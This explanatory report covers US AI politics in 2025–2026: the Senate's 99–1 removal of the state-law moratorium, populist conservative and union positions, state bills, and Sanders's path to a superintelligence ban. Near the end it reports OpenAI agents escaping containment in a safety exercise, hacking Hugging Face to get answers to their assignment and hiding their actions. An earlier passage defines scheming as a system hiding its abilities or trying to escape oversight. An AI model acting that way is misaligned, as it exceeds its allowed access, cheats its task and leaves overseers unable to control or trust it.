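On June 30, unions and churches restated their opposition, and Cantwell's staff collected their statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, writing for more than 40,000 members, said the moratorium would block state laws protecting workers from automation. The Writers Guild of America East gave its members the Senate's phone number. The United Church of Christ's media justice ministry wanted the clause removed before the House voted again. A highway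 safety group wrote about self-driving cars. The groups had to agree on very little, since each could oppose the moratorium to protect the state laws it cared about.

### The last 48 hours

On June 26, Blackburn gave the majority leader, John Thune, a letter signed by her, Hawley and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, asking him to remove the moratorium. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats seemed ready to vote against the moratorium, so its opponents needed only a handful of Republicans.

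Cruz sought Blackburn's vote. Axios reported that she cared most about Tennessee's AI laws and a federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. One of those state laws, the ELVIS Act, bars people from using AI to copy a musician's voice without permission. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. She dropped her planned amendment to remove the moratorium and said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", as quoted in Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). Politico reported that she also hoped Cruz would help advance the Kids Online Safety Act, which his committee handles.

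At 9:55 that night, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), which concluded that the deal would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn had wanted to save. The new text listed those laws as examples of "generally applicable" laws, which were exempt from the moratorium, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act regulates copying voices with AI, so it falls almost entirely on AI companies, and a court could easily find that burden disproportionate. The lawyers thought a comma before the condition made it unlikely that the condition applied only to the last item on the list, the common law made by judges. Even if they were wrong, any company facing a state enforcement action could probably sue and argue the point, which might tie up a law for years.

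Supporters of the deal read it more generously. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* said it "simply adds a few specific mentions" of exempt laws, but acknowledged that critics feared the closing words could undercut those exemptions. That uncertainty alone was a problem for Blackburn, who had given up her amendment in exchange for clear protection.

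By Monday morning more than 130 organizations had made the same argument as the lawyers. They wrote that many recent state laws burden AI "by design" and would therefore fall outside the exemptions. Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts filed an amendment to remove the whole clause.

Conservatives were mobilizing too. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, for The Verge, that Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with good access to the White House, called Steve Bannon at 8 a.m. Bannon had assumed that Blackburn's deal settled the matter, but Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original" and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*. On the air, they attacked "AI amnesty" for large technology companies and urged viewers to call their senators. Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn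 that morning and promised her his audience's support if she left the deal.

At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his show that Blackburn would vote against the moratorium, but a Republican aide told reporters she was still in the deal. Two hours later Blackburn came out against the clause, saying it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Around 9 p.m. she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with Cantwell as cosponsor.

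Cruz still hoped that Trump would rescue him. He later told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" in a conversation that night. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that Davis was texting Trump to ask him to stay neutral, against what Davis described as heavy pressure from Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz. Republicans heard a rumor that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m., but he never did. Davis may have persuaded him, or Trump may simply have wanted his bill by July 4 and seen no reason to fight over one clause. The White House said afterwards that he fully supported the version the Senate passed.

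The Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded that Cruz began to speak about AI at 4:04 a.m. on July 1. He withdrew the compromise and blamed its defeat on China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", among others. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers who had opposed him. According to the gallery, voting on Blackburn's amendment opened at 4:09 and ended at 4:24, with 99 in favor and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

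### What 99–1 measured

An amendment needs more yes votes than no votes, so a 50–50 tie defeats it. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul brought the total to 50, one short. The Senate rejected two other amendments by the same margin a few hours later. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, became the 51st vote when she joined Blackburn's amendment. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also became a cosponsor, according to the Congressional Record, bringing the total to 52. Woolf also names Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republican rebels, so the majority may have been a vote or so larger.

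That leaves more than 45 Republicans who voted to remove a clause that most of them had been ready to accept on Monday morning. By 4 a.m. they had little to gain by defending it, because they would have lost anyway and then had to explain to their governors why they voted against state laws protecting children. Cruz acknowledged as much when he said that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter" (The Hill, quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, also attributed the lopsided result to the way Cruz had written the clause for reconciliation, and warned that the vote did not show how senators felt about preemption. Its caution is worth taking seriously because a unanimous Senate would have suited its cause.

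The vote therefore shows that a bare majority opposed this moratorium and that almost nobody wanted to be seen defending it. The large margin may still have mattered because it made the moratorium harder to revive. Opponents had worried that Thune would put it back in a final package of amendments, which senators usually approve on party lines, but that would have been hard after 99 senators had voted to remove it. Shortly after noon, the Senate passed the bill without the moratorium by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. The House approved the Senate's version, and it became law on July 4.

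Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, but he seems to have acted more from impatience with the amendment process than from a considered view of state laws. He had announced on Sunday that he would not seek reelection, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. During the same session as the AI vote, he dismissed a Democratic motion on another subject as a "show vote" and asked for "one more loud 'no' vote". Judging by the vote log, he seems to have applied this attitude widely. He voted against Democratic amendments on clean energy and Medicaid, a Republican amendment to end wind and solar credits, and the whole bill. He made an exception for the educators' tax deduction, when he joined every other Republican in trying to waive the budget rules.

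### Who deserves the credit?

Bannon and Davis immediately took credit, and people with no obvious reason to flatter them agreed. Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men had been decisive. Van Beek, who had fought the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, said that it "basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe". But after Nguyen's article appeared, Blackburn's spokeswoman, Audrey Cook, disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to leave the deal.

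Both accounts come from interested parties. Bannon and Davis gain influence if senators believe they can flood a switchboard with calls, and Blackburn, like any senator, would not want to appear swayed by a podcaster. The phone call and Bannon's early announcement show that he had direct access to Blackburn and knew her decision before most of Washington did, but they do not show what caused it. On the Senate floor she blamed "problems with the language" of the compromise, the same criticism the lawyers had made the night before. Her written statement, which cited kids, creators and conservatives, more closely resembles the arguments of Davis, who had been warning the White House about harm to children, stolen copyrights and the silencing of conservatives. Most likely the legal analysis gave her a reason to abandon the compromise, and Bannon's promise of support made it safer to do so.

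If Hawley, Paul, Collins and Murkowski had all joined the Democrats, they would have had 51 votes without Blackburn. But Collins and Murkowski signed on to her amendment, not the earlier one from Cantwell and Markey, and it is far from certain that they would have moved before she did. An amendment from a conservative who had negotiated with Cruz and walked away was much easier for Republicans to support. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that breaking her agreement with Cruz had halted what momentum her Kids Online Safety Act had left.

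AI safety advocates can reasonably claim part of the victory. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* credits Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for Law & AI and the advocacy group Encode with building the coalition and getting the legal analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. That day, before Blackburn reversed herself, the article's writer had said that AI safety groups kept "losing every single major policy fight". He admitted the mistake but still thought this was a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. Blackburn had accepted a moratorium that would have suspended state laws on catastrophic risk, as long as she believed it spared protections for children and musicians. He bet that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047, the California bill on extreme risks that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have passed.

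The first part of that argument is hard to dispute. Hardly anyone in the Senate debate defended the right of states to regulate frontier models, and Blackburn's terms showed what she would trade away. The bet is less certain. With strong bipartisan support, New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, which would require safety testing of powerful models. Hawley and Paul had opposed the moratorium before anyone discussed carve-outs, and a principled defender of states' rights would object to a narrow ban too. Still, a moratorium on frontier laws alone would have given the longshore workers, the musicians and most of the attorneys general much less reason to fight, and the actual moratorium failed by only a few votes.

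The tech right helped its opponents by seeking ten years of relief from nearly every state AI law in a bill that Democrats already hated. The industry had allies in both parties when it fought SB 1047, which national Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed, but this time Democrats could not take its side. A political consultant who advised the opposition told Obsolete that the companies had not fully foreseen this. Thierer blamed a broader "animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans, which he called "the differentiating factor."

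Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, saw solidarities in the fight that might not have existed before. But she also said, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," in remarks reproduced in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*. The senators who voted with her side had to agree on even less, because Blackburn's amendment only deleted a clause.

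## Why did populist conservatives join the opposition?

The Republicans who helped defeat the moratorium distrusted AI companies, mostly for reasons other than the risk of catastrophe. Some defended states' rights, while others worried about children, jobs or the silencing of conservatives. A few thought building a machine smarter than people was an offense against God.

### Their reasons

Greene objected on constitutional grounds, calling the moratorium "a violation of state rights" in a post that Woolf quotes. Republican state officials also had their own laws to defend. Blackburn's commitment to state laws is more conditional. In January 2026 she said that Trump had asked her to introduce a bill creating a single federal rulebook for AI, according to *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026). She wants federal protections first, as she did on the night of the Senate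 vote, so a preemption bill with strong protections might win her over, though it would not satisfy someone who opposes preemption on principle.

Concern for children was more widely shared. Paxton, the Texas state senator who had opposed the moratorium, was a teacher and school counselor for more than 20 years. Hawley (2026) wrote in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* that AI's most dangerous frontier is "your child's bedroom", ahead of the boardroom and the battlefield. He recalled inviting the parents of Adam Raine to testify. Raine died by suicide at 16 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from telling them how he felt. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for Hawley's GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or coach them toward self-harm.

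Hawley's argument about jobs is partly economic and partly moral. In a September 2025 speech, he cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. In his op-ed, he described work as a "calling" that supports a family and gives a person independence, so he rejects a universal basic income. "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem," he wrote. He would rather the government helped workers adapt, but was vague about how. According to The American Conservative, such vagueness is common among the right's AI skeptics because the labor question is uncomfortable for Republicans. Hawley has gone further than most of his party. At the Teamsters' convention in June 2026, he attacked AI companies and backed a bill to speed up union contract talks, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders,"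 backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

Bannon thinks fear of losing jobs to AI is already driving young voters away from Trump. Mitchell reports that Trump's approval among them had fallen 42 points in a year, but a fall that large could have many causes.

Resentment of censorship is less evident in the conservatives' proposals. Many conservatives believe that social media companies suppressed their views, and expect AI companies to do the same. Unlike Andreessen, they worry more about the companies than about the government. The stated purpose of Blackburn's bill is to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". Hawley doesn't mention censorship in his op-ed, which covers jobs, data centers and safety. Resentment of censorship probably helped make conservatives distrust the companies in the first place, but it has led to less AI legislation than concern for children has.

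The religious objection has the most radical implications. Joe Allen, for years a correspondent on Bannon's *War Room*, wrote a book against transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including death. He told Woolf that building advanced AI was among "the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". He thinks developers want to make an image of the human mind and then something greater, "a de facto God". Allen calls himself a heterodox Christian but thinks committed atheists should be disturbed too.

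Hawley draws a political conclusion from a similar belief. In the September speech, excerpted in *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025), he said that people are "creatures—not gods". Because there is only one God, he argued, no class of people may rule over the rest. He sees transhumanism as an elite's attempt to escape the limits that make people equal. *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025) quotes him as saying that transhumanism's goal "means replacing common people". His religious objection is therefore nearly the same as his complaint about powerful technology companies.

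Other Christians were much friendlier to the technology. On May 21, 2025, the day before the House passed the moratorium, a group of ministers and other believers sent Trump an open letter, *Christianity in the Age of AI*. Its leading signers were the Reverend Johnnie Moore, who served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and the Reverend Samuel Rodriguez, who spoke at his first inauguration, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. They wanted AI to cure diseases and America to beat its rivals: "There is no alternative. We must win." But they opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They asked Trump to convene an advisory council, or give an existing body the job, and to include people of faith. They did not ask for a ban or say what the country should do if winning the race required building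 such machines.

### How AI safety groups reached them

The Future of Life Institute hosts the ministers' letter on its website, so AI safety advocates were already in touch with religious conservatives before the moratorium fight became public. Several groups had conservatives on staff or hired them. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution in AI development. He told Woolf that the central issue on the right was "man's place in the cosmos". Peyton Hornberger, who handles the group's communications, divides the skeptics' concerns into harms people already suffer and long-term threats to humanity. The group campaigns on both, so a parent who comes to it over a chatbot's effect on a child will also hear about superintelligence.

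The AI Policy Network and Americans for Responsible Innovation present themselves as bipartisan and lobby members of both parties. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation says Hawley was one of the first lawmakers to call for dropping the moratorium entirely. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, came to AI policy through its work on marriage and family. Michael Toscano, the director of its technology program, told Mitchell that the White House should set up a working group on technology and the family, and a council that would let religious Americans speak to Trump's science adviser. He thinks Silicon Valley lacks the wisdom to settle moral questions alone.

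The closest link between the two movements is Humans First, a campaign group. According to Spitfire News, the Center for AI Safety incubated the group before it became independent. Allen left *War Room* to help start it. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, recruits conservatives, and Alexander McCoy recruits people on the left. At a town hall in a Manhattan church in March 2026, three organizers with left-wing backgrounds addressed a mostly liberal audience while Allen sat in a back corner. The organizers wanted politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic, which many AI safety advocates consider the most responsible of them.

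AI safety groups gave conservatives organization and technical arguments, but they did not manufacture the conservative revolt, because the distrust predated these connections. Allen had been attacking transhumanism on Bannon's show for five years before he joined Humans First, and Hawley had been working on AI licensing with Blumenthal in 2023.

### A confrontation in Washington

In early September 2025, the two sides of Trump's coalition met in Washington at the National Conservatism conference, an annual gathering of nationalist conservatives. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the government, compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers in a speech. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, then took the microphone and told him that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with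 national conservatism". Miller called the industry largely globalist, secular and liberal, and said it wanted mass unemployment. *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), a report by The Verge that the Institute for Family Studies reposted, describes the exchange.

Miller, a conservative and AI safety advocate, had long complained that the movement ignored the right. He thinks superintelligence would more likely than not wipe out humanity. But in his own talk that day, he said this argument leaves many people unmoved, so he spent most of his time on what would happen if everyone survived. He predicted that students would stop learning, nobody would have a job, people would prefer artificial partners to marriage, and a machine would take God's place. He wanted his audience to treat the developers of superintelligence as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation,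 apostates to our faith".

Some AI safety advocates disputed Miller's rhetoric against AI companies when *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular in the movement. Many of them have friends or former colleagues at the companies he was denouncing. But his approach suited the conference, where nearly every speaker on AI distrusted the industry, though some thought AI could do good under proper control. Toscano even proposed an alliance with labor unions, because they had long experience with technological change.

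### Three bills

Hawley also spoke at the conference, and on September 29 he and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold Biden's order used. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

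The government's testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". Hawley and Blumenthal defined the term to include AI safety advocates' central fears, such as loss of control and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators by hiding its abilities or trying to escape oversight. The definition also covers serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

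The bill is weaker than those words suggest, because a developer that cooperated could release a model even if it failed the tests. It would still give AI safety advocates much of what they lost when Trump repealed Biden's order, and would go further by having the government run its own tests. The draft federal bill that Senator Blackburn's office published has a section with the same title as the testing program, alongside the GUARD Act.

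The Senate sent the bill to Cruz's Commerce Committee. A year later Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By then they could point to swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites. Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and signaled that the House would not act on AI before the midterms.

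In Florida, DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" that was mainly about families and consumers. Companies would have needed a parent's consent before letting a minor use a companion chatbot, which imitates an emotional relationship, and would have had to remind users that they were talking to a machine. Parents could also have opted their children out of AI tools at school. *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026) reports that violators would have had 45 days to fix a problem before facing fines of up to $50,000. Humans First campaigned for the bill even though these provisions had little to do with catastrophic risk.

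The Florida Senate passed DeSantis's AI bill 35–2 on March 4, 2026, but it died in the House nine days later, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026). DeSantis tried again in a special session in April. In a video released an hour before it began, he called AI billionaires "the new digital Epsteins", after the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican, refused to take up the bill and said he hoped Washington would act first. The Trump administration had contacted Perez to discourage the bill, but he was also feuding with DeSantis and blocked the governor's vaccine bill the same day, according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. The AI bill might therefore have failed even without pressure from the administration.

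White House pressure is much easier to see in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative with a background in technology, introduced House Bill 286 in January 2026. According to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the bill would have required large frontier developers to report serious incidents and to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, such as AI help in making weapons, and separate plans for protecting children from chatbots. It would also have given legal protection to employees who reported violations. A House committee endorsed the bill 8–0.

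On February 12, the White House sent Utah's legislative leaders a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), whose one sentence of argument called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. In a report by KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them. The House majority leader set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote. Republican legislators objected to the pressure in a joint letter, which the law firm Mintz (2026) quotes.

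Both sides had reason to argue about what kind of bill Fiefia's was, because Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted child safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "Kids AI Safety Bill", though half of it concerned catastrophes. Utah's House speaker, Mike Schultz, sympathized with the White House because he thought states should not legislate on national security. He promised to advance another Fiefia bill, which covered only companion chatbots, and the House sent it to the Senate (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*). This supports Transformer's prediction after the moratorium vote that Republicans would protect children but give up rules on frontier models, although one state is a small sample.

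Despite his defiance, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary in June after campaigning on AI. It is hard to say how much the issue helped him, because voters were also angry about data centers and voted out other incumbents the same night, including the Senate president (KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026)).

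### How far the alliance goes

Most populist conservatives want to change Trump's mind on AI without breaking with him. In May 2026, Humans First organized a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser, asked for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. These demands go further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that the signers attacked "unelected elites" in the industry and praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership". Allen told Spitfire News that AI was not why he supported Trump, and that the president had been wrong more than once recently.

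Blaming executives and advisers lets these activists oppose the policy while staying in the coalition, but it leaves them with little leverage if Trump himself disagrees. In September 2026 he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". Most elected Republicans are also less committed than the activists. The American Conservative places the overwhelming majority in a pro-business middle that usually sides with the tech right, but says sustained voter anger could move them.

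A progressive who wants to keep AI out of warfare, or an AI safety advocate who wants to stop an arms race, would also get limited help from this part of the right. When Hawley held a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026 about AI agents that hack computer systems, his Republican colleagues Rick Scott and Joni Ernst mostly wanted to stay ahead of China, and Ernst praised the technology's military uses (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The only weaponization that Hawley's own evaluation bill lists as a danger is by America's adversaries.

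A conservative can want to regulate AI companies without believing in an AI catastrophe. At the hearing, Hawley promised a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He was applying ordinary product law to AI agents. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, and if one shut down a hospital or a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. Hawley does take the larger danger seriously enough to mention "existential threats to humanity" in his evaluation bill, and AI safety researchers testified at his hearing. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wanted mandatory evaluations while companies were still developing and using models internally. The difference between evaluations and liability matters because a lawsuit normally follows the harm. The threat of a lawsuit may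 make a company more careful, but a lawsuit would come too late to remedy the human extinction that AI safety advocates fear.

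## What do labor unions and progressives want from AI policy?

Like Hawley, labor unions want AI companies to be liable for the harm they cause, but the unions mostly mean harm at work. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, published its program, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in October. None of its eight priorities concerns human extinction or AI that escapes control.

### What the unions ask for

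The AFL-CIO wants employers to negotiate with unions before they bring AI into a workplace, as they have with other technologies for over a century. If jobs disappear anyway, it wants workers to get advance notice, income support and retraining.

The AFL-CIO wants employers to be required to tell workers what data they collect and get their consent. A person would have to review automated decisions, and workers could appeal those about pay, schedules, discipline, hiring or firing. Workers could also use their professional judgment to override an AI system, especially when lives are at stake. The federation wants AI systems tested before and during use, protection for workers who report misuse, and large financial penalties for companies and employers whose systems hurt people. It also sees surveillance as a threat to unions, since monitoring software can alert managers when someone says the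 word "union".

In June 2026, delegates from the AFL-CIO's 65 unions met in Minneapolis and easily passed a resolution telling politicians that they could stand with Big Tech or with working people, but "you can't do both". Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that speakers attacked "bossware", software that monitors employees, and "surveillance pricing", in which companies use personal data to set prices. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, dismissed California Governor Newsom's recent order on AI as "just more research". Delegates also called for an economic strategy that covers AI, manufacturing, infrastructure and trade, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *Summary Resolutions Passed 30th AFL-CIO Convention*.

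AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler told Semafor that unions would try to influence state and local AI laws (*AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*). Federal preemption could block those laws, so the federation has a reason to oppose it whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

Individual unions want protections that suit their trades. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) adopted a program called *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026. The union wants to keep screens away from pupils through second grade, with exceptions for disabilities and other compelling needs, and to keep elementary pupils from using AI themselves. It would ban companion chatbots for children until they are at least 16. It also wants teachers to have an enforceable right to bargain over which AI systems their schools buy, and it promised to defend teachers who refuse untested systems. The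 AFT opposes the unrestricted use of AI in warfare as well.

Actors worry about digital copies of themselves. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, led a presentation on AI at the Minneapolis convention. *SAG-AFTRA ‘On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace’* (2026) extends the actors' concern to everyone, warning that "this is about you" if a company can copy your voice or use your work to train your replacement. The AFL-CIO's program would require companies to get creators' consent and pay them before training AI on their work.

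Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, wants the federal government to require a safety driver in robotaxis, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. Of all these demands, his comes closest to a job guarantee, because a company would have to employ someone in each car even if the car could drive itself. O'Brien used to support Senator Bernie Sanders and has lately grown closer to Trump, so he can make his case to both parties.

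Public employees fear that politicians will use AI as a pretext for cutting jobs and services. AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution for the union's August convention, says many officials are already doing this. It blames holes in state and local budgets on the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, from which the Senate had removed the moratorium.

### Who should own AI?

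A union contract binds the employer but not the company that built the AI system. AI populists direct their demands at that company and its owners. Branch (2025), testifying for Public Citizen before a House committee in December 2025, said the only real question was whether AI would serve the public or "a narrow set of powerful corporate actors". On this view, a rule against one abuse is worth having, but it still leaves the same few people deciding how companies use AI and keeping most of the profit.

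Some AI populists want the public to own part of the industry. Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced a bill in June 2026 to create a national investment fund. A one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies would pay for it, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In a New York Times op-ed, he called the tax a 50 percent "ownership tax" and argued that AI companies had built their products on "the collective knowledge of humanity". A Townhall column that quotes the op-ed accuses him of wanting to socialize the entire industry.

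Shuler was skeptical of public stakes too. She told Semafor that having AI companies hand over equity had not necessarily been labor's vision of a better economy. AI safety advocates have a separate reason for caution. A government that owned half of the leading AI companies would profit from their growth, so it might be less willing to slow them down.

Other proposals would tax AI without giving the public any ownership. The AFT wants a "tech tax" on AI profits, large-scale automation and data centers to fund schools, health care, pensions and retraining. Gage describes a "token tax", apparently a charge on the fragments of text that models process, as a way to press AI companies to negotiate. The tax would raise the price of using AI, so the threat of it could win concessions even if it never became law.

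### Stopping the data centers

Data centers give AI populists more leverage than taxes do, because companies can't expand without them and local residents can often block them. Gage reports that 61 percent of voters oppose a data center near their home and 14 percent support one, and that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Huq (2026) reports in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* that opponents won 46 of 47 local referenda in November. AI populists hope that slowing construction will give the public time to demand broader rules, though some think data centers are the wrong issue to tie to AI regulation.

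In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a national moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists many of the conditions those laws would have to meet. New centers could not raise consumers' utility bills, harm the environment or take taxpayer subsidies. Local people would need the power to reject them, and developers would have to use union labor and pay prevailing wages.

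The promise of union labor didn't win over the construction unions, which want those jobs now. At the Minneapolis convention, Lynch and other leaders rejected a moratorium. She told Axios that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities would need them. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides, but argues that construction unions could use their position to demand safety, job protection and a share of AI companies' profits. The AFL-CIO has not yet settled the dispute, and its 2025 program does not mention data centers.

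Free-market critics say the moratorium would hurt the consumers it is supposed to help. Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026) argues that an AI company makes money only by selling people something worth more to them than its price, so both sides gain. The article supports ending subsidies, as Sanders does. Its argument is weaker for neighbors who pay higher electricity bills without buying anything from the company, and they make up much of the opposition.

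### NAFTA and campaign money

Tom Perriello, a Democratic candidate for Congress, compared preemption to the North American Free Trade Agreement, which many unions blame for the loss of factory jobs. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026), he recalled planning not to raise AI for the first few months of his campaign, so that he could first win trust by talking about the cost of groceries, rent and health care. But voters asked him about it at every event in his first week. People who go to campaign events aren't typical voters, but he had expected the subject to put them off.

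The AFL-CIO had already cited NAFTA as a mistake to avoid, because companies and investors took the short-term gains while working families suffered. The comparison works better politically than economically. NAFTA changed where companies could profitably build things, whereas preemption would mainly stop states from responding to AI's effects. Even without preemption, employers could replace workers with AI under most existing state laws.

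Progressives also want candidates to refuse the industry's money. On October 1, 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked all Democrats to reject donations from AI billionaires. He said progressives were succeeding in making a leading AI super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). Six days later, the progressive group Guardrails Action sent candidates a letter of demands, warning them to commit to safety regulations or face "active, mobilized opposition", as Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million in advertising against industry-backed candidates, Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.

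### How Sanders came to superintelligence

Sen. Bernie Sanders was citing warnings of catastrophe well before he proposed to ban superintelligence. The first finding in his March data center bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences". The bill cites two Future of Life Institute texts, the 2023 pause letter and a 2025 statement on superintelligence, according to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, his office's announcement of the bill, quoted Musk on his willingness to slow down, and Hassabis and Amodei on their willingness to do so if others did the same.

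But when Sanders appeared with union leaders that April, he talked about jobs. He accused Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other billionaires of wanting to replace human workers, and predicted that millions of drivers could lose their jobs within a decade.

Sen. Bernie Sanders gained a much more vivid example that summer, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. On September 3, Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Sanders and Casar also pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development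 if their safeguards fell behind.

Sanders's argument about power is compatible with this one. He said that humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", which is close to what he had told the union leaders about jobs. An AI safety advocate would add that a publicly owned superintelligence could be just as dangerous, and Sanders's bill would ban one too.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

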